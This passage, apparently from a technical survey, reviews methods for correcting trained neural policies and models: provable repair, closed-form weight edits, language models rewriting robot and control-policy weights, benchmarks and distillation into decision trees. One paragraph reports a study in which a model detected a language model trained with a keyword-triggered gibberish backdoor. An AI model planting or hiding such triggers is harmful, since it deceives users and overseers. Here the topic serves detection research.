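Provable repair is the only one of the three methods that comes with a guarantee, and it lost none of the correct points in the sample. But the guarantee covers only ten slices of a five-dimensional region, and the network still violates the property outside them, where 290 sampled faults remain. Cautious fine-tuning removed all the sampled faults outside the slices but added a few on them.

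Provable repair had clearer side effects on images. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to correct a classifier on 752 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning. On handwritten digits obscured by fog, one fine-tuning setting did better than provable repair. It gained 60 points of accuracy on new foggy digits and lost 3.2 on clear ones, while provable repair of the last layer gained 46 and lost 5.9.

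None of this shows that aircraft will stay apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most verification of the system has covered single advisories, not the closed loop. When they analyzed the closed loop, they found the compressed prototype unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses verification to guide repairs to controllers and reports the combined time for both.

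### The closed-form update

When the conditions are equations and not inequalities, an editor doesn't need a linear program. A single formula gives the change to a weight matrix:

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

- K has one row for each chosen input. The row, called a key, lists the activations that enter the layer.
- V has one row for each key, and lists the wanted change in the layer's output.
- Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. KKᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of keys, which measures how much they overlap.
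- I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The number λ keeps the change small, at the price of missing the targets slightly.
- The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which compensates for the overlap between keys.

For the first corridor edit, K is the single row (0, 2, 1) and V is −0.5, so KKᵀ is 0² + 2² + 1² = 5. With λ = 0, the formula gives (0, 2, 1) × (−0.5/5), which is the change found earlier. With λ = 1, the divisor is 6, so g(1) falls by only 0.42, which is still just enough. Adding the key for x = 0 to K, and its wanted change of 0 to V, gives the second corridor edit.

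The formula comes from methods for editing facts in language models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes these methods as treating a layer as an associative memory, with the layer's input as the key and its output as the stored value. The key might represent "the Space Needle" and the value might contain information about Seattle. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME, the method in the localisation experiments described earlier, computes a change that produces the new value exactly, while its successor MEMIT computes the best compromise between many edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J in about 7.4 hours, most of it spent calculating the target values.

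MEMIT also protects existing behaviour. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update, which in the notation used here is

ΔW = (C + KᵀK)⁻¹KᵀV

C summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, so the update changes the weights less along directions that are common in those keys. If C is λI, the two formulas give the same result, and the update protects all directions equally.

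In the corridor, C can be computed from the other four positions. If the editor then asks for a drop of 0.5 at x = 1, g(1) falls by only 0.24 and the agent still goes right. If the editor asks for a drop of 1, the values of g become 0.27, −0.09, 0.07, 0.22 and 0.73, and all five actions are correct. The compromise weakens the correction, but it protects the other states well enough that the editor can ask for a larger drop.

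### A robot that misread its instruction

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj applied the first formula in November 2026 to π0.5, a robot policy with about 3.35 billion parameters. Its vision-language model processes camera images and a written instruction, and a second part, the action expert, uses the result to produce arm movements. Abbas and Seraj tested the policy on 16 simulated tasks it had not been trained on.

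When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl. To find out why, the researchers replayed 21 of these decisions with the same images and changed only the words. Renaming the cube made no difference, but moving "in the bowl" next to "cube" left only one to three of the releases. The policy had apparently applied "in the bowl" only to the banana. With the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", the unedited policy succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 3 of 32 for the original wording.

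The edit makes the network process the original wording as it processes the explicit one:

1. Run both wordings on six recorded failures and save the activations in 17 layers of the vision-language model.
2. For each layer, take 72 keys from the original wording. Of these, 32 come from parts of the camera images and 40 from positions that hold standard text and the robot's own state.
3. Set each row of V to the layer's contribution at that position under the explicit wording minus its contribution under the original.
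4. Compute ΔW with the formula, setting λ to a thousandth of the keys' average squared length.

On 128 held-out starts, the edit raised the number of successes with the original instruction from 27 to 106. It turned 81 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. If the edit had no effect, each changed outcome would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 7 × 10⁻²².

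A large enough disturbance might help by accident, so Abbas and Seraj also tried an update of the same size in random directions. It succeeded in 9 of 64 attempts. On the same starts, the unedited policy succeeded in 13, the policy with the distilled edit in 50, and the unedited policy with the explicit wording in 57. The edit therefore recovered most of the benefit of rewording. These results are strong evidence that the edit's content matters. However, the edit changed 13.4% of the policy's stored values, though most of them very slightly.

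### Where the edit works

The researchers then wrote the same correction into other parts of the policy. The action head in the table is the final layer, which outputs the commands. The last two columns cover tasks that the edit was not designed for.

| Place of the edit | Cube then banana, of 64 | Pick up eyeglasses, of 32 | Cube left of bowl, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Vision-language model | 55 | 25 | 20 |
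| Vision-language model, smaller edit | 41 | Not run | Not run |
| Vision-language model and action expert | 43 | Not run | Not run |
| Action expert | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Action head, smallest change | 0 | Not run | Not run |
| Action head, gated | 30 | 12 | 1 |

The head edit that failed completely was similar to the corridor's first edit. It was the smallest change that stopped the early release, but it pushed the gripper towards closing almost as strongly when the robot was approaching the banana. In 94% of attempts, the gripper closed in the first batch of movements, before the arm had reached anything. The gated edit had little effect on the approach because it used a direction that separates the approach from the early release.

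The computed change was about as large as the weights in the action expert, but typically 1.7% of the weights' size in the vision-language model. Abbas and Seraj conclude that a correction should be made where the working input and the failing input first differ, which here is in how the policy reads the instruction. The comparison covers only one fault and one rewording, so their conclusion is a reasonable guide but not an established rule.

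Held-out tests confirmed both transfers. Success rose from 22 to 44 of 64 with the eyeglasses and from 8 to 36 of 64 with the cube to the left of the bowl. Success at placing the cube to the right stayed at 0 of 32. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and the researchers' explanations for it are untested. These gains are also side effects, because an edit that unexpectedly improves two tasks could equally have harmed two.

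### Faults that did not yield

Other kinds of failure resisted editing:

- Perception: when told to stack a yellow block on a red one, the robot often reached for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. Three edits that strengthened the distinction each scored 21 of 64, against 28 without an edit.
- Missing skill: the robot never picked up a flat box, whose long side was wider than its gripper. The best of ten edits turned the wrist to a usable angle in all 16 attempts, but the robot still never succeeded.
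- Contact: a mustard bottle slipped out of the gripper, and nothing in the recorded decisions predicted which grasps would hold.

Abbas and Seraj also used the language model Claude Opus as a blind editor in seven separate sessions. Each session covered one task with a different kind of failure, and the model had no access to the other sessions' work, the researchers' own results or the web. In each session it could inspect activations and try at most two computed edits, but it could not use gradients or automated search. The researchers then scored each submission on 64 starts withheld from every session.

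Only the editor with the cube and banana succeeded. It found independently that rewording stopped the early release, and it wrote the gated head edit in the table, which changed 1,024 values and raised success in this test from 11 to 27. The gains from the edits for the eyeglasses (18 to 27) and the mustard (8 to 11) were within the noise, and the other four editors submitted the policy unchanged. One of those four later had more time to work on stacking three cubes. Its new edit cut the number of times the gripper closed on air from 73 to 5 in practice runs, but held-out success rose only from 35 to 39 because the robot still could not place the third cube precisely.

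The researchers advise editing when some input already makes the network behave correctly, and training when none does. Their results fit this advice, but with only one task for each blind editor and one clear success, they can't rule out other explanations. Someone must also find the working input before the method can be used. The researchers released a tool that carries out the remaining steps. It raised success from 8 to 36 of 64 on new starts, but they have run it only on this task.

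### How much noise a test contains

Each of these comparisons used paired seeds, so both policies began from the same simulated starting conditions. But when Abbas and Seraj reran policies with unchanged weights, about a third of the paired outcomes flipped between success and failure. On one task, placing a box of butter, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts and then in 8 of 16 from the same starts. The distilled edit succeeded in 10 of 16, which would have looked like harm without the rerun. Small variations in the simulator's calculations on graphics processors may be the cause, but nobody has confirmed this.

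The smallest difference that such a test can reliably detect (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) is about

2.8 × √(q/n)

where n is the number of pairs and q is the share that differ. With q = 0.3, this is 27 percentage points for 32 pairs, 19 for 64 and 14 for 128. The rise of 62 points on the misread instruction is far above the limit. The finding that the edit harmed none of the other 13 tasks is weaker, because those tests used only 16 or 32 pairs each and could easily have missed a loss of 15 points.

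An earlier study by the same researchers shows that a small gain can be misleading. Lowering the threshold at which the gripper closes appeared to raise success at stacking the yellow block from 23 to 36 of 64 attempts, but a rerun with no changes also moved the score from 26 to 35. When the researchers built the lower threshold into the network as a single bias weight, it scored 27 of 64 on that task, the same as the unedited policy. Across seven tasks, the edit fixed 37 attempts and broke 37 others.

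## Language models that rewrite policy weights

Before using the closed-form update, someone has to work out which outputs should change, and on which inputs. A general-purpose language model can do that part too. It takes a network's weights, often printed as text, and a description of the task, and returns new weights. Takehi, Teoh and their colleagues at MIT named this weight-space programming in a blog post on 2 November 2026.

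The repaired policy drives a car in Kinetix, a simulated physics world. Before the edit, the car drove into a ramp and stalled. GPT-6 Astra read the policy's 171,664 weights and changed about 6,000 of them (3.5%) in a single reply. It had no tools, so it could not test the edit. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

That is strong evidence for this one edit, since it is compatible with a true failure rate of at most about 0.3%, but weak evidence about how often such repairs work. Kundu, who repeated the study's main experiments with another model, points out that most of the original results come from one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules and no controls.

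### Two policies with faulty rewards

Kundu made two failing policies by training them on bad rewards. In MountainCar, the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed, but Kundu rewarded each bit of progress to the right. The policy learned to push right at every step and never reached the flag on the right-hand slope. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags, but Kundu penalized coming to rest as much as crashing and didn't penalize hovering, so the policy hovered until time ran out.

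Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 each environment's source code, the policy's weights and a record of one failed episode, but did not mention the rewards. He asked Claude five times for each policy, and each time it had one reply and no tools. He had decided beforehand to count an edit as correct if the edited policy succeeded in at least 90% of 1,024 episodes.

| | MountainCar | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
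| Success before the edit | 0% | 0% |
| Success after each of five edits | 100%, then 99.9% four times | 85.6%, 84.9%, 72.7%, 67.7%, 85.0% |
| Weights changed by the best edit | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Success of a hand-written controller | 100% | 80.3% |

All five MountainCar edits passed and all five LunarLander edits failed, although three of the LunarLander edits did better than the hand-written controller. The five MountainCar edits amount to fewer than five independent tests, because four of them were nearly identical. Those four shared a small flaw in which a car at rest always set off to the left. This added about 11 steps per episode and caused one failed episode, when the car backed into the wall and ran out of time.

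Claude's diagnoses were sound. In all five replies for LunarLander, Claude noted that the network held the lander's vertical speed at zero and hardly responded to its height, which Kundu confirmed by measuring the network's outputs. Claude never guessed how he had trained the policies, and nothing in the prompt would have revealed it. The edits corrected the behaviour but not its cause, so the behaviour would probably return if someone resumed training on the old rewards.

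### Grafted controllers

Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". In every MountainCar edit, Claude rewrote one hidden unit to compute tanh(k·v), where v is the car's velocity and k is 1,000, or 10,000 in one of the edits. This is close to −1 when the car is moving left and +1 when it is moving right, except at very low speeds. A second unit passes the signal to the output, so the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is the textbook solution. In the best edit, the other units still compute their old scores, but the new signal is so much larger that the old scores no longer matter. The other four edits disconnect the old units from the output.

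For LunarLander, Claude rebuilt the landing program that comes with the environment's software. The prompt mentioned this program but did not include it, so Claude must have recalled it. The edited networks chose the same action as the program in 86–90% of the states they visited.

A graft can also make the corridor correction that no change to a single weight could make. Suppose an editor adds three hidden units to the corridor network, with output weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5:

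new g(x) = g(x) − 0.5·max(0, x) + 1·max(0, x − 1) − 0.5·max(0, x − 2)

| x | max(0, x) | max(0, x − 1) | max(0, x − 2) | Graft adds | g before | g after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among the listed positions, the agent's action changes only at x = 1. The agent now goes left from about x = 0.83 to x = 1.2. This range includes x = 1.1, where the owner probably wants the agent to go left, and excludes x = 1.6, where the earlier edit to the three output numbers accidentally reversed its direction.

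The editor only needs to know that the network's value at x = 1 is below 0.5, not how the network computes it. The original units still compute 0.4, and the graft subtracts more than that.

Gross gives the general construction. For an input f that takes only whole numbers, two units make an exact step:

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c) = 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise

The corridor graft subtracts the step at 2 from the step at 1 and multiplies the result by −0.5. A unit in the next layer can combine several conditions. For example, if g₁ and g₂ are steps, the unit max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1. With enough units, an editor can write any rule of this kind into a network.

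A graft is therefore the line of code "if x = 1, go left" translated into weights. Anyone who copies the weights also gets the correction, which is not true of a separate line of code or an activation edit. But someone still has to express the fault as a condition on the inputs, just as they would for the line of code.

The original car repair was also a graft, though a more modest one. According to Kundu, Astra added a separate path through a few units in each layer. The path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network then takes over. Kundu's best MountainCar edit resembles this design, while the other nine replaced the trained policy.

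### Programs written as weights

Language models may be good at grafts because they are good at programming. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write complete policies for small games, first as Python programs and then as weights. The results suggest that models learned to write good programs before they learned to translate them into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580 at a miniature version of Breakout, but its network scored about 31. Astra, released in September, wrote networks that scored half to two-thirds as high as its programs.

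Language models can also translate the networks back into code. Two models each turned one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This network was much simpler than a trained one, since about 4% of its weights were nonzero and its units behaved like switches.

The method did poorly on tasks that no short program can solve. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 97%. A graft should therefore work best for faults that someone can correct with a rule such as "push in the direction of motion", and less well for faults whose correction depends on noticing when the camera image looks wrong.

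### Near-silent units in a robot

*Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) describes a Siemens experiment that avoided writing the condition in terms of pixels. It used a simulated two-armed robot controlled by π0.5, the policy that Abbas and Seraj edited with a formula. Coelho and Solowjow chose tasks on which the robot kept getting stuck in the same way. In one task, the closed gripper got stuck a few centimetres above a bell.

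Claude Opus 5.5 made the edits. It had tools, so it could run the robot, record activations and test each attempt:

1. It identified the failure from the simulator's exact measurements.
2. It searched the activations of the action expert, the part that produces the movements, for a pattern that marked the stuck state.
3. It looked for units that were almost never active. Of 73,728 units in the action expert, it found six, all in the last layer.
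4. It rewrote the connections of two of these near-silent units, one for each arm, so that they respond to the stuck state and add a corrective movement.

Overwriting a unit whose activation is near 0 loses little, because the unit contributes almost nothing to the output. But the survey covered only certain tasks, and the six units may be useful in others.

Each edit changed about 6,000 of the policy's 3.35 billion parameters. Claude could revise an edit using practice scenes. The hammer edit took four attempts. The researchers then froze the edits and tested them on new scenes. The basket policy in the table had already received extra training for its task.

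| Task | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Reversing the edits tested whether the corrective movement itself caused the improvement. The reversed bell edit raised the gripper instead of lowering it. In the first 100 test scenes, hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 and successes fell from 91 to 64. The reversed basket edit cut successes from 70 to 34 out of 100, and reversing the hammer edit removed its gain. Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference. These controls rule out the explanation that almost any disturbance would help a stuck robot.

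The edits had side effects. In both the hammer and basket tasks, the robot failed in about one in nine of the scenes it had solved before the edit. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since Abbas and Seraj saw many outcomes flip with no change to the weights. The basket correction also never switches off completely. It changes the arm movements 2.4 to 3.5 times as much near an object as in other phases of the task.

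Two other tasks did not improve. When lifting a can into a pot, the robot gripped the can too high. The edit lowered its approach, but not far enough, and success rose only from 38% to 41%, which could be chance. The edits for turning a switch did not do well enough in practice to reach the final test.

Coelho and Solowjow also cite a similar approach in *Repairing Robot Policies with Weight Space Programming* (2026), in which Stranghöner and colleagues wrote controllers that depend on the robot's state into unused units of policies trained by imitation.

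The Siemens edits make more use of the trained network than the MountainCar edits did. The new units use the policy's own activations to detect when the robot is stuck, so nobody has to define "hovering above the bell" in pixels. The edit still has to add the corrective movement, and it does not change whatever made the robot stop above the bell.

### Redirecting existing skills

An edit can also direct a network to a skill it already has. The robot in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* could turn on a stove, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source" it picked up a plate. GPT-6 Astra corrected such mistakes by moving the stored row for a misread word towards the row for a word that the robot understood:

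new row = (1 − α)·old row + α·target row

The strength α ranged from 0.5 to 1. Some targets were the average of several rows, which is useful when a word could refer to more than one object.

Each of three separate editing sessions raised success on the same 765 held-out instructions, from 86.3% to 88.0%, 89.4% and 92.0%. The best edit, which changed 65 rows, fixed 48 failures and caused 4 new ones. Moving the same rows equally far in random directions gave 85.2%. Replacing each row with Astra's chosen target gave 90.5%, not clearly different from 92.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying which words the robot misread and what they should mean.

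The edit is also guaranteed not to change the network's output for instructions that contain none of the edited words, because the network receives exactly the same numbers as before if the images are the same. Few other weights can be edited with this guarantee, because few are used only for inputs that a person can list.

Takehi and colleagues' edit to a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also uncovered a skill the model already had. Before the edit, the model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations of two layers, and removed it by changing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

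Kundu obtained a similar improvement by changing different weights. Claude raised the same model's score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by rescaling the last layer and adjusting the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Rescaling alone raised the score to about 21% or 22%, and it has the same effect as raising the temperature, which any user can do without changing the weights. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped. Takehi and colleagues likewise concluded that editing had removed an obstacle to an existing ability but could not add a missing ability.

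A correction that works on the tested inputs may still fail on slightly different ones. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models edited the weights of other language models to teach them new tasks, using sixteen examples of each task. The edits usually preserved general language ability, but they did not work when the prompt was worded differently.

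### With and without a simulator

Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, measured how much an editor gains from testing its edits. A network with 253 weights had learned to steer a tractor along a path. When Oksanen moved the network to a simulated tractor whose wheels respond more slowly, the tractor strayed more than two metres from 352 of 512 test paths.

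Claude Fable 5.1 identified the cause of a policy's failure much more easily than it calculated weight changes that would fix it. In ten separate runs, it proposed one edit per run without any simulation. All ten runs gave the same plausible explanation, that the wheels lag behind the steering command and the policy overcorrects. Only two of the edits repaired the policy, and three made it worse.

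Oksanen then let Fable and GPT-6 Astra test up to 25 proposals each in a simulator. The score in the table is the average steering error in centimetres plus 200 times the share of failed paths, so lower is better.

| Controller | Simulation used | Failed paths, of 512 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | None | 352 | 190.5 |
| Repaired by Astra | 25 tests | 0 | 7.8 |
| Repaired by Fable | 25 tests | 1 | 9.4 |
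| Random search, five runs | 25 tests | 1 to 28 | 15.4 (median) |
| Random search, five runs | 1,000 tests | 1 to 9 | 10.0 (median) |
| Further training, best run | 20 million steps | 0 | 2.8 |
| Pure pursuit, a standard steering rule | 12 settings tried | 0 | 7.0 |

Both language models did better than a typical random search with the same number of tests. Further training gave the most accurate steering, but it needed about ten times as much simulation as the 25 tests, which amount to at most 1.9 million steps. On the real tractor, the controllers written or repaired by the language models needed no human intervention, and their steering errors were about the same size as those of pure pursuit.

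Astra changed 144 of the 253 weights and kept much of the trained network. Fable set 227 weights to zero and used 25 others to write its own controller, so only Astra repaired the old policy in the ordinary sense. Each model had only one session, so this difference may not recur in other sessions. Oksanen also cites work by Lehmann on game policies, in which Astra rebuilt the network and Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits.

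Testing makes it harder to judge what an editor has understood. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. In a possible example cited by Oksanen, Salloum and Ali designed an ordinary optimisation method based on the published logs of Takehi and colleagues' language-model repair, and it achieved a larger improvement with fewer runs of the network.

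### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built a benchmark of 42 tasks to measure these skills more systematically. Thirteen of the tasks ask a language model to fix a network, such as a failing physics policy or a language model that loops. The scoring formula penalises side effects:

score = gain × e^(−2.23·D) × (1 − 0.1·u) × (1 − 0.1·c)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. D is the drop in performance on tests of other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. Suppose an edit achieves 80% of the possible improvement and uses both budgets in full. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, if performance on the other tests doesn't drop, and about 0.52 if it drops by 10%.

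On the repair tasks, average scores ranged from 0.19 for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.57 for GPT-6.1-sol, which attempted only nine of the thirteen tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40. These scores are lower bounds, because an automatic audit scores suspicious runs 0 until a person reviews them, and nobody had yet reviewed any. The averages also include repairs to language models, which are much larger than the policies and which the agents largely failed to repair without damaging other abilities, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents repair small policies.

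Another five tasks test whether a model can tell impossible edits, which would require knowledge the network never had, from edits that are hard but possible. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about as well as guessing, and the other two models scored lower. When a language model writes an edit, that is therefore not a sign that the edit can work. The editor in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* did reject nearly all of its later candidates, but it could try them in a simulator.

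### A repair that broke the safety requirement

A penalty for side effects covers only the behaviour that someone tests, but in a small enough environment a model checker can cover everything a requirement refers to. Gross used one on a taxi that carries passengers around a 5 × 5 grid and has a 10-unit fuel tank. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel left.

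In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a network that met this requirement with probability 1. The network chose the best action in only 37.9% of states, but its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the requirement. The language model was then given a list of the mistakes and edited the weights to correct them. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The network still chose the wrong action in at most about 110 states, but the taxi's route now ran into the fault every time.

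Gross's program sent the language model the new probability from the model checker, a sample of the taxi's choices and one simulated trip, without indicating which choices had lowered the probability. The next edit restored it to 1. A developer who had looked only at accuracy would have accepted the broken version as a large improvement.

Model checking requires an exact description of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. The largest environment in these experiments had 16,496 states, far fewer than any Atari game. The guarantee also covers only the requirement as written. Of six networks that always completed two jobs, two never completed the third job in a three-job version of the task.

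### How much the editors understood

It is now possible to correct some trained policies by writing new weights. Language models have done this in one reply on small control tasks, and the Siemens edits passed tests on new scenes with a policy of more than three billion parameters. These results do not show that the editors understood what the networks had learned. Most of the MountainCar and LunarLander edits bypassed the learned computation, and the two successful repairs of Qwen3.5-0.8B changed different weights.

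The best evidence of understanding comes from a very small network. Oksanen asked Astra how changing each weight of a steering network would affect the tractor's steering stability near a straight path. Astra correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all 248 weights that had one, and Fable did so for 227. Changing a single weight can therefore have a predictable effect when the editor knows the machine's equations. Oksanen also cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

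Language models have detected something unusual in larger networks without working out what it does. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra picked out the altered model in all ten runs when the poisoned text had been mixed in throughout training, but it never identified the keyword. An editor would still need to find out which behaviour to remove.

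Goworek and colleagues found a similar gap with policies. They trained a policy on a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra correctly identified the game and its three-by-three grid of holes from the weights alone. But it wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the "do nothing" action. An edit based on that description could have removed the only action that hits the moles.

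## Policies designed to be corrected

A policy is easier to correct if its developer planned for corrections. The developer can write the policy as readable rules, make it decide through named quantities, store its preferences separately, or put a program around it that blocks bad actions, instead of working out afterwards what the weights mean.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on the input, each of which leads to another test or to an action. The original corridor policy is a tree with no tests, only the action "right". To correct it, the owner can add two tests at the top so that the agent goes left if x is between 0.8 and 1.2. This can't change the action for any other x, because a tree has no shared weights.

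Good trees are hard to train from scratch. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore copy a trained network into a tree, a process known as distillation. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each state it visits and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to a weighted sample of these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
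4. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because the tree's mistakes can take it to states that the network never visited.

Each example's weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q in that state, which is the expected return lost by taking the worst action. In the corridor with exact values, the weight is 1.9 at x = 3 and 0.73 at x = 0, so an example at x = 3 is 2.6 times as likely to be sampled. This weighting makes the decision tree much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and actions) for a perfect score, while a similar method that treats all mistakes as equally bad needed 7,967.

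Bastani and colleagues carried out a complete correction in a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to stop a ball from falling off the screen. Both the network and its 31-node tree earned the maximum score, but a program that searched all the permitted starting states found one from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The researchers found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added one node at the top of the tree to replace that action. The program then proved in under five seconds that the edited tree never loses, a closed-loop guarantee that most of the corrections described so far lack.

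The original network did not fail from that starting state, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. A distilled tree is a new policy and needs its own tests, even if it scores the same as the network.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
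| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees grow quickly as the task gets harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace one decision through a deep VIPER tree but cannot work through the whole tree. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance.

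A computer can still check a tree that is too large for a person to read. For each of five states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the input could move before the 769-node tree changed its action. Each calculation took under three seconds. Reluplex, the verifier used on ACAS Xu, took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a network in four of the states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

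The Pong tree also used simpler input than most policies do. It tested quantities such as the ball's position and speed, which the researchers had already extracted from the screen. A tree that tested individual pixels would be much harder to edit.

### Logic rules that go back into the network

A developer can also train a network that is already close to a set of rules. In Baugh, Dickens and Russo's *Neural DNF-MT* (2025), each unit behaves like a logical AND or OR. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and a unit computes

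output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

For an AND unit, the bias b is the largest absolute value among the weights minus the sum of all the absolute values. An OR unit has the same bias with the opposite sign. With two weights of 6, the AND bias is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the output is tanh(6), or almost 1. If one is false, the output is tanh(−6), or almost −1. Changing the bias to +6 makes the output true when at least one input is true.

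The network is trained with PPO, with extra penalties that push units towards a clear true or false. A program then removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. If the policy is deterministic, each unit is now equivalent to a logical rule, and an edited rule can be translated back into weights.

Baugh and colleagues tested this in a small corridor with three doors, where the agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of squares in front of it. One trained policy consisted of three rules:

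- Turn right if the agent is not in an open doorway, there is no closed door directly ahead, and the square two steps ahead is out of view.
- Go forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of the view.
- Use the "toggle" action, which opens doors, if there is a closed door directly ahead.

The researchers then changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal from the square in front of it instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed. In the rule-based policy, they added a condition to the "forward" rule and wrote a second "toggle" rule. They put the edited rules back into the network, which completed the task in the fewest possible steps without retraining. A second variant, in which the agent had to stand on the goal and toggle it, also required one new condition and one new rule.

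This is much closer to editing ordinary software than any of the weight edits described earlier, but only part of the policy is readable. A conventional image-processing network computes conditions such as "closed door ahead", and the researchers had to work out after training what each condition meant. If that network mistook a wall for a door, correcting it would be as hard as correcting any other network.

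Training was also less reliable. Of 32 runs, 6 never learned to finish the corridor and one produced a policy that could not be converted to rules. In that policy, an OR unit had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, so its third input mattered most. Rounding set all three weights to 6. In one situation this changed the unit's output from −0.86 to 1, and the policy selected two actions at once.

Rounding did more damage on harder tasks. At blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%, and the share of situations in which the policy disagreed with a published strategy rose from 21% to 28%. In a taxi game, the researchers could not train the rule-like network directly, so they distilled it from an ordinary one. After rounding, the distilled network failed to complete the job from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault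 and Baugh, 2025) reduced such losses by splitting units that had learned several rules at once, but it tested this on classification, not on policies.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes only part of the policy readable. One network converts the state into named quantities, called concepts, and a second part chooses the action from the concepts alone. A person who notices a wrong concept, such as "the door is open" when it is closed, can override it before the policy acts.

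The choice of concepts limits which corrections are possible. Suppose a corridor agent's only concept is "x is at least 2". It receives the same information at x = 0 and x = 1, so it cannot be corrected to go left at one and right at the other. Adding the concept "x is at least 1" makes this correction possible because it distinguishes the two positions.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. Its method avoids concept sets that merge states whose actions have very different Q-values. It selected from 12 candidate concepts for CartPole, 44 for MiniGrid (a grid world with keys and doors) and 228 for Pong.

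To test overrides, they deliberately undertrained the agents and then corrected a random half of the concepts while the agents ran. The table compares the resulting reward with that from the best alternative method of choosing concepts.

| Task | Advantage of the selected concepts after overrides |
|---|---|
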